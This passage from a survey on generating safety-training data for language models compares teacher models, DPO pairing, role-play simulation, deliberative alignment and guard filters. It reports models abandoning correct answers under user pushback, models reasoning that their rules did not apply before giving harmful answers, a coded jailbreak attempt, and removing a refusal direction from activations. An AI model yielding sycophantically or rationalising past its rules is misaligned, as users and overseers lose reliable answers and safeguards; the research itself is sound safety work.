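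The researchers used the pairs to train a preference model and then LLaMA-7B. People compared the resulting model with models trained by AI feedback and by context distillation, which used only the good prompt's replies. The two ratings in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

| Size of teacher | RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | AI feedback | 5.62 to 3.38 | 5.88 to 3.12 |
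| 7 billion | Context distillation | 4.51 to 4.49 | 5.73 to 3.27 |
| 30 billion | AI feedback | 4.71 to 4.29 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| 30 billion | Context distillation | 4.80 to 4.20 | 5.72 to 3.28 |

The lead over AI feedback was large with the small teacher but nearly vanished with the larger one. This makes sense, since a larger model is a better judge and relies less on a ready-made ranking. For harmlessness, the bad prompt added almost nothing when the teacher was small.

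### When the ranking misleads

A good prompt doesn't always produce the better reply. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) attributes this to the randomness of generation and the model's limited grasp of instructions. The method therefore uses the contrasting prompts again to score the finished replies, then applies DPO.

Ranking replies by model size has worked better than Kim and colleagues' admission would suggest. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with replies from a model half that size, and always marked the larger model's reply as chosen. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Training on these pairs raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter student, Tülu 3, from 57.2 to 63.4 on 11 tests of general ability. The original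 Tülu 3 data, which came from much larger models with GPT-4o as the judge, had raised it to 63.0.

The student was about as good as the better of its two teachers, so it can't just have copied them. A toy experiment shows that it learned from the difference between their replies. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used an average of 5.9 bold headings per reply. Supervised fine-tuning on replies with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a reply with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. DPO had taught the model to use more headings, but not how many to use.

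That is useful when the difference is one of quality, but two models also differ in other ways. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a feature of style can predict which reply is the chosen one. If the chosen replies have the feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected ones with probability $p_r$, a guess based on it alone is right with probability

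$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%. The student can then rank 75% of the pairs correctly by looking for bullet points. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. If the pairs come from many models, and each model's replies are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, the gaps tend to cancel.

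In their tests, preference data from many models, ranked by a judge, improved a small OLMo 2 student by 4.8 points on average, while data from single pairs of models lowered its score by 0.1 points. This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the many-model data using a single pair, including with a larger OLMo 2 student. The choice of student and teachers may explain part of the difference. Adding more models without a judge recovered some of the loss for most students, so using a variety of models is an easy precaution.

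The ranking also fails when both replies are too good. Geng and colleagues found that training a student to prefer replies from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse, possibly because it learned to avoid replies that were better than its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that newer and stronger teachers also brought no improvement at first, probably because the chosen and rejected replies had become too alike. The model's developers eventually combined pairs ranked by model size with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1.

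A larger model can also be worse in some respect, and ranking replies by model size teaches the student that fault. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on pairs ranked by size alone brought it to 35%, and reversing the labels on the same pairs brought it down to 0.6%. The larger teacher was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way. The risk is greater still for safety. Wang and colleagues found that using a stronger model's replies as the chosen ones made little difference to general performance but made students significantly less safe.

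### Playing everyone affected

In Constitutional AI, the model writes a critique by following a general instruction to look for harm. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, thought that a model would write a better critique after seeing what its advice might lead to. Their system, MATRIX, has one model act out the consequences.

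Suppose a user asks how to steal money from a bank, and the model drafts a list of steps. The model then invents and plays a robber, a member of staff, a police officer and the money. The robber follows the draft one step at a time. When the robber walks in with a gun, the staff member secretly sets off the alarm. The police arrive and arrest the robber, and the money stays in the bank. The same model also acts as a moderator, which rejects impossible actions, decides which characters could know about each event, and notes the harm each action might do. Finally, the model summarises the scene and uses the summary to criticise and rewrite its draft.

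The simulations are slow to run, with up to four roles and 12 actions each, so Pang and colleagues trained the model on the simulations and the finished replies so that it could answer in a single step. They started from an "uncensored" model, one without safety training, and used 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests.

On four sets of 100 requests, GPT-4 preferred the 30-billion-parameter student to one trained by critique and revision in 76% to 90% of comparisons. The results against RLCD were closer. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, MATRIX won 44% of comparisons and lost 41%. In 875 ratings of replies to harmful questions, volunteers also preferred the 13-billion-parameter student to GPT-4, which was much more capable overall.

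The comparison with Constitutional AI seems less fair. In a printed example, the rival method receives only a general instruction to avoid saying anything harmful, and it goes on to recommend gloves to a would-be criminal. In Bai and colleagues' method the model writes a fresh critique of each draft. Pang and colleagues' proof that MATRIX does better has the same weakness, since it treats the rival critique as fixed text. The proof requires that

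$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1 - \sqrt{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

where $\xi$ is the chance that the fixed critique leads to a good reply on the question where it works best, and $\lambda$ grows as the critiques from the simulation become less reliable. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\xi$ has to be below 0.48. Pang and colleagues call the condition fairly easy to meet, but a single question on which the fixed critique nearly always works would usually break it.

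MATRIX depends on a teacher that can portray bad behaviour convincingly, and safety training can damage this skill. After training on harmless replies alone, the student beat the original model 89.3% of the time. When Pang and colleagues then ran simulations with this student to improve its replies further, its win rate dropped to 21.4%. Adding helpful replies and simulations to the training data raised the win rate to 93.3% without the further simulations and 95.6% with them. A developer who wants to repeat the process therefore has to preserve the model's ability to play harmful characters such as the robber.

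*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later role-play method in which one model alternates between attacker and defender, and credits it with robust safety.

### Reasoning over the text of a policy

With all of these methods, the student sees good replies but has to work out the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment also teaches it the rules and how to apply them. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes these steps:

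1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give it a request together with the part of the safety policy for that kind of request, and have it write its reasoning and a reply.
3. Have a judge model that can see the policy score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the reply.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge for the reward.

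The reasoning refers to the policy, so the student learns what the policy says even though the prompt doesn't include it. In one example, a user asks o1, the first model in the series, how to take payments that the police can't trace for a pornographic website. The user writes the request in a simple letter code and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, cites the policy's ban on helping people break the law, concludes that the code is a trick, and refuses.

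This method needs a teacher that can reason well about a written policy and a judge that can detect when the teacher has reasoned badly. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless requests, whereas safety training usually improves one at the expense of the other. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from this method.

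Outside researchers have since tested deliberative alignment on open models, usually with a larger model as the teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that students picked up the style of reasoning but kept some of their old unsafe habits. Many of the harmful requests that got an unsafe reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time when the student was sampled eight times. The unsafe replies were also closer to what the student would have written before training, as measured by KL divergence.

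This suggested a fix that needs no further training. Pathmanathan and Huang picked the reply, out of eight, whose internal representation was least like the original model's. Attack success rates on three tests fell by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. Scores also fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test. They describe this loss of ability as minimal, but many developers would consider it substantial.

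Other work questions how much of the recipe is necessary. The survey of reasoning models cites a finding that short, simple reasoning can make a student about as safe. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues for teaching with cases. The model generates varied safety scenarios and learns from its own reasoning about them, without using rules to filter the data. The paper reports better safety and less over-refusal, and concludes that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules.

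### From rules to a character

A constitution can also describe an assistant's character. Anthropic had been training Claude's character since 2024 but had not published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, each with about ten first-person statements. The humorous character, for instance, finds ways to bring some lightness to serious subjects. Other characters were loving, sarcastic, devoted to the good of humanity, or deliberately malicious.

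In the first stage, the teacher, an open model called GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts. The student, a much smaller model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. In the second stage, the student generates its own training data. It writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia entry about itself, and holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. It then trains on all of this text by supervised fine-tuning.

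The first stage assumes that the teacher can play the character, and the second assumes that the student has already learned enough about the character to add details. The conversations were more varied than the reflections, but not always more interesting. In one, two sarcastic copies had a long discussion about watching paint dry.

The second stage made the character more stable. Maiya and colleagues started conversations with a reply from the original model, then had the trained model continue. They measured how well a classifier could identify the character from the continuation, with 1 as the top score. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after both, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 0.66 to 0.86. GLM 4.5 Air, the original teacher, also judged the replies after both stages more coherent than those after the first stage alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons. Maiya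 and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may bias the results.

Maiya and colleagues report no loss of general ability except in the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But in their own results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the humanitarian character and to 47.4 with the loving one, well beyond the margin of error. A developer who wants an honest assistant should probably check for this. The first stage also takes all the chosen replies from one model and all the rejected ones from another, which Curci and colleagues warn about. Learning the teacher's style is partly the aim when the goal is a new manner of speaking. It is more of a problem when the goal is safety, which Maiya and colleagues barely tested. In their main example, Llama declines, in several different voices, to say where to buy steroids.

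Later studies suggest that training a model to play a character can change the model less deeply than its replies indicate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared models trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace with models trained on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. It used a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate which statements the model treats as true. With equal amounts of data, training on bad advice shifted the probe's reading in a Llama model by 0.44, while character training shifted it by 0.17. The character training also left the models less likely to defend their claims when challenged.

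Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a character survives further training that rewards the opposite behaviour. They first taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, including an arbitrary preference for certain cheeses, using documents about the constitution, context distillation with reasoning about the rules, and reinforcement learning with a judge. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained versions to 60%. By 120 steps the rates were about equal. A version trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

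The character training did affect the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model, trained with the same rewards, did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

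## Choosing which model writes the replies

A larger model usually writes better replies than a small student model. But its replies differ from the student's in wording, length and reasoning. The student may learn those differences instead of the safe behaviour, or lose some of its abilities while imitating the larger model. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, partly because they give the teacher different tasks and train the student in different ways.

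### Where small teachers fail

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of the largest model in Anthropic's original experiments. Zhang trained the model on about 10,000 of its own rewritten answers. The trained model then wrote two replies to each harmful question, GPT-4o picked the less harmful one, and Zhang ran DPO on 5,000 of these pairs.

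The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%. But the final model sometimes failed to stop at the end of a reply. In one example, it repeatedly offered further help and wished the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang traced the fault to the rewrites, many of which contained repeated emojis.

Zhang calls this model collapse, but that term usually refers to the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on model-written data. Here the cause was a visible flaw in one batch of data, which a simple filter could probably have caught.

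The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, also fell by 9.8%. Zhang attributes this to the model refusing toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics. The score fell by 3% on the first turn and 19% on the second, so the model's repeated farewells, which clutter the conversation, seem a more likely cause.

Zhang concludes that it may be that only larger models can improve themselves. The experiment included only one size of model, so it can't show this. Zhang proposes a modest remedy, in which the small model would still write the rewrites and a stronger model would clean them up.

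Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, studied the critique step alone, without training a student. They made four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters less likely to refuse by removing one direction from their activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests and criticised and rewrote its answers.

The two models based on Llama removed much of the harm. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often identified no problems in their harmful answers, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

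The four models were about the same size, so size doesn't explain these results. Suppressing refusals probably explains some of them. After this change, Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It still scored between 68% and 88% on the categories of a multiple-choice safety test. It could recognise harm when the question was in the right format, so a developer who gets poor critiques from a small model should try other prompts before looking for a larger teacher.

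### Small models that taught themselves

Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, argue that safety alignment requires a less capable teacher model than general alignment does, because good replies to harmful requests resemble each other and safety is a narrower subject than human values as a whole. They tested this with PT-ALIGN, a method in which LLaMA2-13B, a pretrained model without safety training, wrote almost all of its own data.

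The model divided ten kinds of harm into topics and wrote requests for each topic. It then wrote two replies to every request, one safe and one deliberately toxic. For each kind of reply, people wrote only the beginning of an instruction, and the model completed it. This produced 16,020 pairs of replies from fewer than 50 human annotations. The model imitated sample requests and replies written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, so a stronger model played a small part.

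The student learns from both replies. Apart from an averaging factor, the loss for a request $i$ with safe reply $p$ and toxic reply $n$ is

$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(p_t \mid p_{<t}, i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t \ge t^*} \log\big(1 - P_\theta(n_t \mid n_{<t}, i)\big)$$

The first sum is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second penalises the student for giving the toxic reply's words a high probability. It starts at $t^*$, the first position where the two replies differ, so the student isn't penalised for any opening the replies share. Xu and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.4.

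They also trained the model on the same data in other ways and compared the results on the helpful, honest and harmless evaluation:

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 81.4% |
| SFT on the safe replies | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| DPO on the pairs | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| PT-ALIGN's loss | 98.3% | 81.4% |

Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 60 comparisons, so SFT's five-point loss in helpfulness is a difference of three answers, while the gain in harmlessness is 14. On a stronger test, a set of automatically generated attacks, the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 0.5%. The rate for Meta's chat version of the model was 5.1%.

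DPO did surprisingly badly with these pairs. Xu and colleagues made the two replies as different as possible, which may have let the student reach a low DPO loss without learning much about safety. They also seem to have applied DPO directly to the pretrained model, whereas developers normally run SFT first.

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) worked with even smaller students, of 1 to 2 billion parameters, in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*. Their method, Self-MOA, runs in a loop. Fine-tuned copies of the student expand harmful requests and disguise their intent. The student answers each request several times, and two outside models score the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The student then trains on pairs of its own answers with a variant of DPO that weights safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01. The loop then searches for new requests that the improved student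 gets wrong.

Saha and colleagues report a 12.41% improvement in safety with as little as one-eleventh of the data in a human-labelled set of about 70,000 examples. On attack prompts, the students were 41.2% safer than before training and 17.1% safer than the same models trained on the human-labelled set. On harmless prompts, their helpfulness fell by about 4%, slightly less than it did with the human labels.

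The students were commercial models whose safety training Saha and colleagues undid by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. This could have hidden the models' knowledge of safety without erasing it, in which case Self-MOA only had to bring it back. The judges, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, were much larger than the students. The results show that a very small model can write useful replies when a larger one judges them, but they don't show that the small model could also judge them.

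### Teachers that are too large or too small

Teaching a student to reason about safety is harder for both models. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with deliberative alignment. The teachers wrote reasoning and replies for 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The researchers then tested the students on 250 other prompts.

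Models trained to reason were better teachers than ordinary models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones, but only down to a certain size. A teacher with 7 billion parameters sometimes wrote harmful replies, and its student did worse even after a filter had removed those replies. Shi and colleagues chose a teacher with 14 billion parameters.

They suggest that a small student can't follow the reasoning of a much more capable teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) describes a similar effect, the "learnability gap", in which small models can learn less from long reasoning, or from a large teacher's reasoning, than from simpler examples. The gap was larger for models that had only been pretrained than for those that had learned to follow instructions. It was usually smaller for models specialised in mathematics, which suggests that small models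 struggle partly because they lack background knowledge.

A larger study did not support the preference for smaller teachers. Pathmanathan and Huang combined seven teachers with six students and found that a student's safety didn't consistently rise or fall with the size of its teacher. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies, but some worked poorly with particular students. Using a teacher with the same base model as the student didn't reliably help either.

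Pathmanathan and Huang found that the general ability of a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters fell by 48% to 57% when the student learned from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion. A developer can therefore rule out teachers much weaker than the student, but has to try the rest to choose among them.

In the final results of Shi and colleagues, the attack success rate of their smallest student on one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 42.8% to 6.9%, compared with 11.7% for standard deliberative alignment. They credit the smaller teacher, but their method also includes a second round of training focused on the kinds of attack the student had failed to resist, which could account for much of the difference.

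### When the source gives the answer away

Preference pairs create a different problem, because DPO teaches the student whatever distinguishes the chosen reply from the rejected one. This is where the evidence against stronger teachers is most striking. Wang and colleagues gave their six students some initial safety training before running DPO, always with the same prompts. The table gives the attack success rate for each way of making the pairs, averaged over the students:

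| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student's best | Student's worst | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% |
| Chosen reply in an existing dataset | Rejected reply in that dataset | 26% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Student's | 55% |
| Chosen reply in the dataset | Student's | 57% |

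The student's own ranked replies gave the lowest rate for all six student models. The three arrangements that paired an outside reply with the student's own were far worse than the rest. On average, GPT-4o's replies were no worse than the other outside replies, and they gave the highest rate for only one student.

Wang and colleagues think that when GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies, a student could satisfy DPO by sounding more like GPT-4o, without learning what makes a reply safe. The training loss on these pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected replies almost perfectly. With self-written pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected replies overlapped.

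Pairs can also be too hard to tell apart. Students were safest when the classifier had moderate success at telling the two replies apart. When it had very little success, the replies probably differed too little in safety, or the labels contradicted each other.

The strongest support for this explanation comes from two rows of the table that use the same chosen replies, taken from the existing dataset. The average attack success rate was 26% when the rejected replies also came from the dataset and 57% when they came from the student. Only the rejected replies changed, so the quality of the chosen ones can't explain the difference.

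It is less clear which cues the students used. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs that compared the dataset's replies with the student's. They matched the average length of the chosen and rejected replies, removed stray formatting, and kept only pairs in which both replies were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% without these changes, and 49%, 60% and 53% with them, respectively. If style reveals which reply was chosen, it must be through some subtler feature.

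The three worst arrangements may also have done badly because no judge checked that the chosen reply was the safer one. The students already had some safety training, so many of their rejected replies may have been safe, and DPO would have taught them to avoid those too. In the self-written and pooled arrangements, a reward model ranked the replies, which should have prevented most such mistakes. The fairest comparison is probably between those arrangements, where self-written replies have a much smaller advantage (14% against 22% or 28%).

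Some of these differences are also too small to trust, because the test used one judge and only 100 prompts per student. For Qwen2-7B, the gap between using its own replies and using those from the pool of 11 models was only three harmful replies. A cruder keyword-based measure favoured the pool, which had the lowest or joint lowest rate for all six students. Such measures usually look for stock refusal phrases, so they can miss a reply that avoids the harm in other words. The main finding still holds, because a gap of 40 points across six students is far too large to be chance.

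### How far a reply lies from the student

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected reply, so the student can't take the same shortcut, but an outside teacher can still move it far from its original behaviour. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma about KL divergence.

Let $p$ be the student's distribution over replies before safety training, and suppose that a filter accepts only safe replies. Let $\alpha$ be the total probability that the student gives to accepted replies. Let $p^+$ be what remains of the student's distribution after the filter removes the unsafe replies and the rest are scaled up to add to 1. Then for any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted replies,

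$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

For every accepted reply, $p = \alpha p^+$, so $\log(r/p) = \log(r/p^+) - \log \alpha$, and averaging over $r$ gives the result. The term $-\log \alpha$ is the unavoidable divergence from giving up unsafe replies. The average of $\log(r/p^+)$ is extra divergence, which is zero only if $r$ is the filtered student. The filtered student is therefore the closest to the original student of all the safe distributions that training could aim for.

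Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's shed, and the student has three possible replies:

| Reply | Student | Filtered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that suggests asking the neighbour | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Instructions for breaking the lock | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The filter accepts the two refusals, so $\alpha$ is 0.20. Training towards the filtered student costs $-\log 0.20$, or 1.61 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The teacher always refuses too, but it divides its refusals differently. This adds

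$$0.10 \log\frac{0.10}{0.75} + 0.90 \log\frac{0.90}{0.25} \approx 0.95$$

for a total of 2.56 nats.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure. The teacher's usual refusal is more helpful than the student's, yet the formula only penalizes the difference. Lee and colleagues caution that low divergence alone does not determine how well the trained student will perform.

Filtering also wastes a lot of data when the student usually complies with harmful requests. In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the student that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The student writes its reasoning and reply, a guard model discards unsafe results, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction. The student answers harmless requests as usual. ThinkSafe is thus a form of context distillation that uses only a two-sentence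 prompt.

The instruction can change the balance between refusals. If it led the student to divide them 0.60 and 0.40, the extra cost would be 0.05 nats and the total 1.66, still well below the teacher's. In general, the teacher's average divergence exceeds ThinkSafe's by

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's average extra distances from the student on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ is the extra distance that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe stays closer to the student as long as this quantity is positive, but a badly worded instruction could make it negative.

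Lee and colleagues also tested filtering without the instruction. On Qwen3-8B, this raised their combined score for harmful replies and over-refusal, where lower is better, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%. But they kept a prompt only if five sampled replies were all safe. The student in the shed example would pass that filter about 0.03% of the time, compared with 67% if one safe reply out of five were enough. A less strict filter might therefore have done much better.

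### Self-written replies against larger teachers

The contrast is sharpest for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with training on two existing safety-reasoning datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1. SafeChain's teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the student. STAR-1 consists of 1,000 examples that a judge selected from a larger teacher's output.

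| | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, average of three tests | 62.6% | 60.4% | 48.4% | 37.4% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 5.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
| Reasoning, average of four tests | 45.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 44.0% |

ThinkSafe produced the safest student and lowered its reasoning score by one point, compared with five for SafeChain and three for STAR-1. The ThinkSafe student still gave harmful replies to more than a third of the harmful requests.

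SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same prompts, so the replies must account for most of the difference between them. But ThinkSafe's replies also benefit from the instruction to refuse, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of teacher alone. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. They gave the instruction to two models of similar size from different families and had each write data for the other.

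The DeepSeek model's combined safety score rose by 14.3 points when it learned from the Qwen model and by only 8.0 when it learned from itself, but learning from Qwen also weakened its reasoning. The Qwen model lost 22.6 points on reasoning when it learned from the DeepSeek model. This evidence suggests that self-written data is better for preserving a student's reasoning than for maximising its safety.

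A larger DeepSeek student, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off between safety and reasoning. STAR-1 gave it a better combined safety score than ThinkSafe (13.6% against 19.1%, where lower is better), but reduced its reasoning score from 67.7% to 64.5%, while ThinkSafe left reasoning almost unchanged at 67.6%. For Qwen3-8B, all three methods raised the reasoning score by more than two points, and ThinkSafe was much the safest.

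Familiar data usually does less damage, but the relationship is loose. A result from Lee and colleagues illustrates this warning about KL divergence. They measured how predictable the training data was to Qwen3-1.7B using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35, yet the student reasoned slightly better after training on STAR-1, scoring 65.0% against 64.4%.

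A stronger teacher can also be clearly the better choice when it has knowledge that the student lacks. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to revise harmful requests until they fooled DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 then explained how each trick worked and how to recognise it, and wrote a refusal. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on 1,000 of these explanations and compared it with students trained on 1,000 examples from each of three other methods.

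The average attack success rate was 6.7%, compared with 31.3% for ThinkSafe, 46.9% for STAR-1 and 70.5% for SafeChain. The student's general ability did not fall. Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, which were harder than those in the other datasets. But instructing the student to refuse probably couldn't have produced the same explanations, so the result is still an exception to the case for self-written data.

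Developers can also use on-policy training, in which the student learns from text it writes during training instead of a fixed set of replies from either source. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance of safety and reasoning with this method.

### Matching the teacher to the student

It makes sense to try the student first, because its own replies are easy to test. A developer can give it a few hundred harmful requests with and without an instruction to refuse, and measure what share of the unsafe replies become safe. *Reducing the Safety Tax* calls this share the teacher flip rate and uses it to search for better instructions. If the rate is high, the student can probably write its own refusals, which is the best choice for a small reasoning model that has little ability to lose.

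Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may not work on a student without any safety training, because the student may have no knowledge of safety for the instruction to bring out. LLaMA2-13B still did well in PT-ALIGN with a handful of examples from a stronger model. It would be reasonable to try a few good examples before having a stronger model write all the replies.

If the student's data is poor, the developer should find out which skill is missing. A model that writes acceptable replies but can't pick the best one needs an outside judge, as in Self-MOA. One that fills its replies with emojis needs a filter. A larger teacher is most useful when the student lacks knowledge, such as the right crisis line for a user's country or how a new kind of jailbreak works. Even then, the developer could use the larger model only for the replies that need this knowledge.

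Since size is a poor guide, the developer should try several teachers on a small sample and test each student's reasoning as well as its safety. A teacher from the student's own family isn't necessarily safe, partly because of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait.

The training method matters as much as the teacher. With SFT, an outside teacher's replies can work well, and the main risk is a loss of reasoning ability. When using DPO for safety, the developer should draw both replies from the same source or from a varied pool and have a judge rank them, rather than always choosing one model's replies and rejecting another's.

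A student can also learn from outside replies in SFT and from its own in DPO. Wang and colleagues trained their safest students this way, first with SFT on 100,000 examples from existing datasets, half of them about safety, and then with DPO on the students' own ranked replies.

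## Checking the data for errors and repetition

Some replies will be harmful or wrong, and many will resemble each other, whichever model writes them. Checking 100,000 replies by hand is impractical, so developers rely on automatic filters. Each kind of filter misses certain faults, and a poorly designed one can also remove the examples that would help the student model most.

### What a guard model lets through

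Suppose a teacher writes 10,000 replies, 3,000 of them unsafe. A guard model catches 90% of the unsafe replies but wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 350 | 2,700 | 3,050 |
| Kept | 6,650 | 300 | 6,950 |

About 4.3% of the remaining replies are unsafe. In general, if a share $u$ of the replies is unsafe, and the guard rejects a share $c$ of the unsafe replies and $f$ of the safe ones, the unsafe share afterwards is

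$$\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

The result depends heavily on $u$. If the teacher had written only 300 unsafe replies, the same guard would have left 30 among 9,245, or 0.3%. Better instructions for the teacher can therefore help as much as a better guard. In the original example, a second guard with the same error rates would cut the 300 unsafe replies missed by the first to 30, but only if the two guards' errors were unrelated. That seems unlikely, because a reply subtle enough to get past one guard will often get past another.

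The 350 safe replies that the guard wrongly rejects probably aren't a random sample. A guard is most likely to make this mistake on answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, and those answers are in the data to prevent over-refusal. If the safe replies include 700 such answers and all the mistakes fall on them, the filter removes half of them. A developer should measure the guard's error rate separately for each type of prompt.

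A guard also detects only the kinds of harm in its training labels. Flattery about a bad business plan and code that is worse than the model could have written are not unsafe. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed 500 ordinary answers with 250 examples of flattering business advice and 250 of deliberately poor coding. A language model that checked the examples one at a time often missed the poor coding. It did better when it also received a forecast of what the whole dataset would teach.

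To make the forecast, one model reads a sample of the data and reports any patterns, and another rates how strongly these encourage each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with the student's existing tendencies. Given one case in which training caused a misbehaviour and one in which it didn't, the forecast rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best model asked directly for a prediction.

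Chen and colleagues then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. On multiple-choice tests, all four students picked up less misalignment from the filtered data than from the full set. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, measured misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Deleting the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked about as well, so the evidence for this filter is weak.

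### Judges, reward models and duplicates

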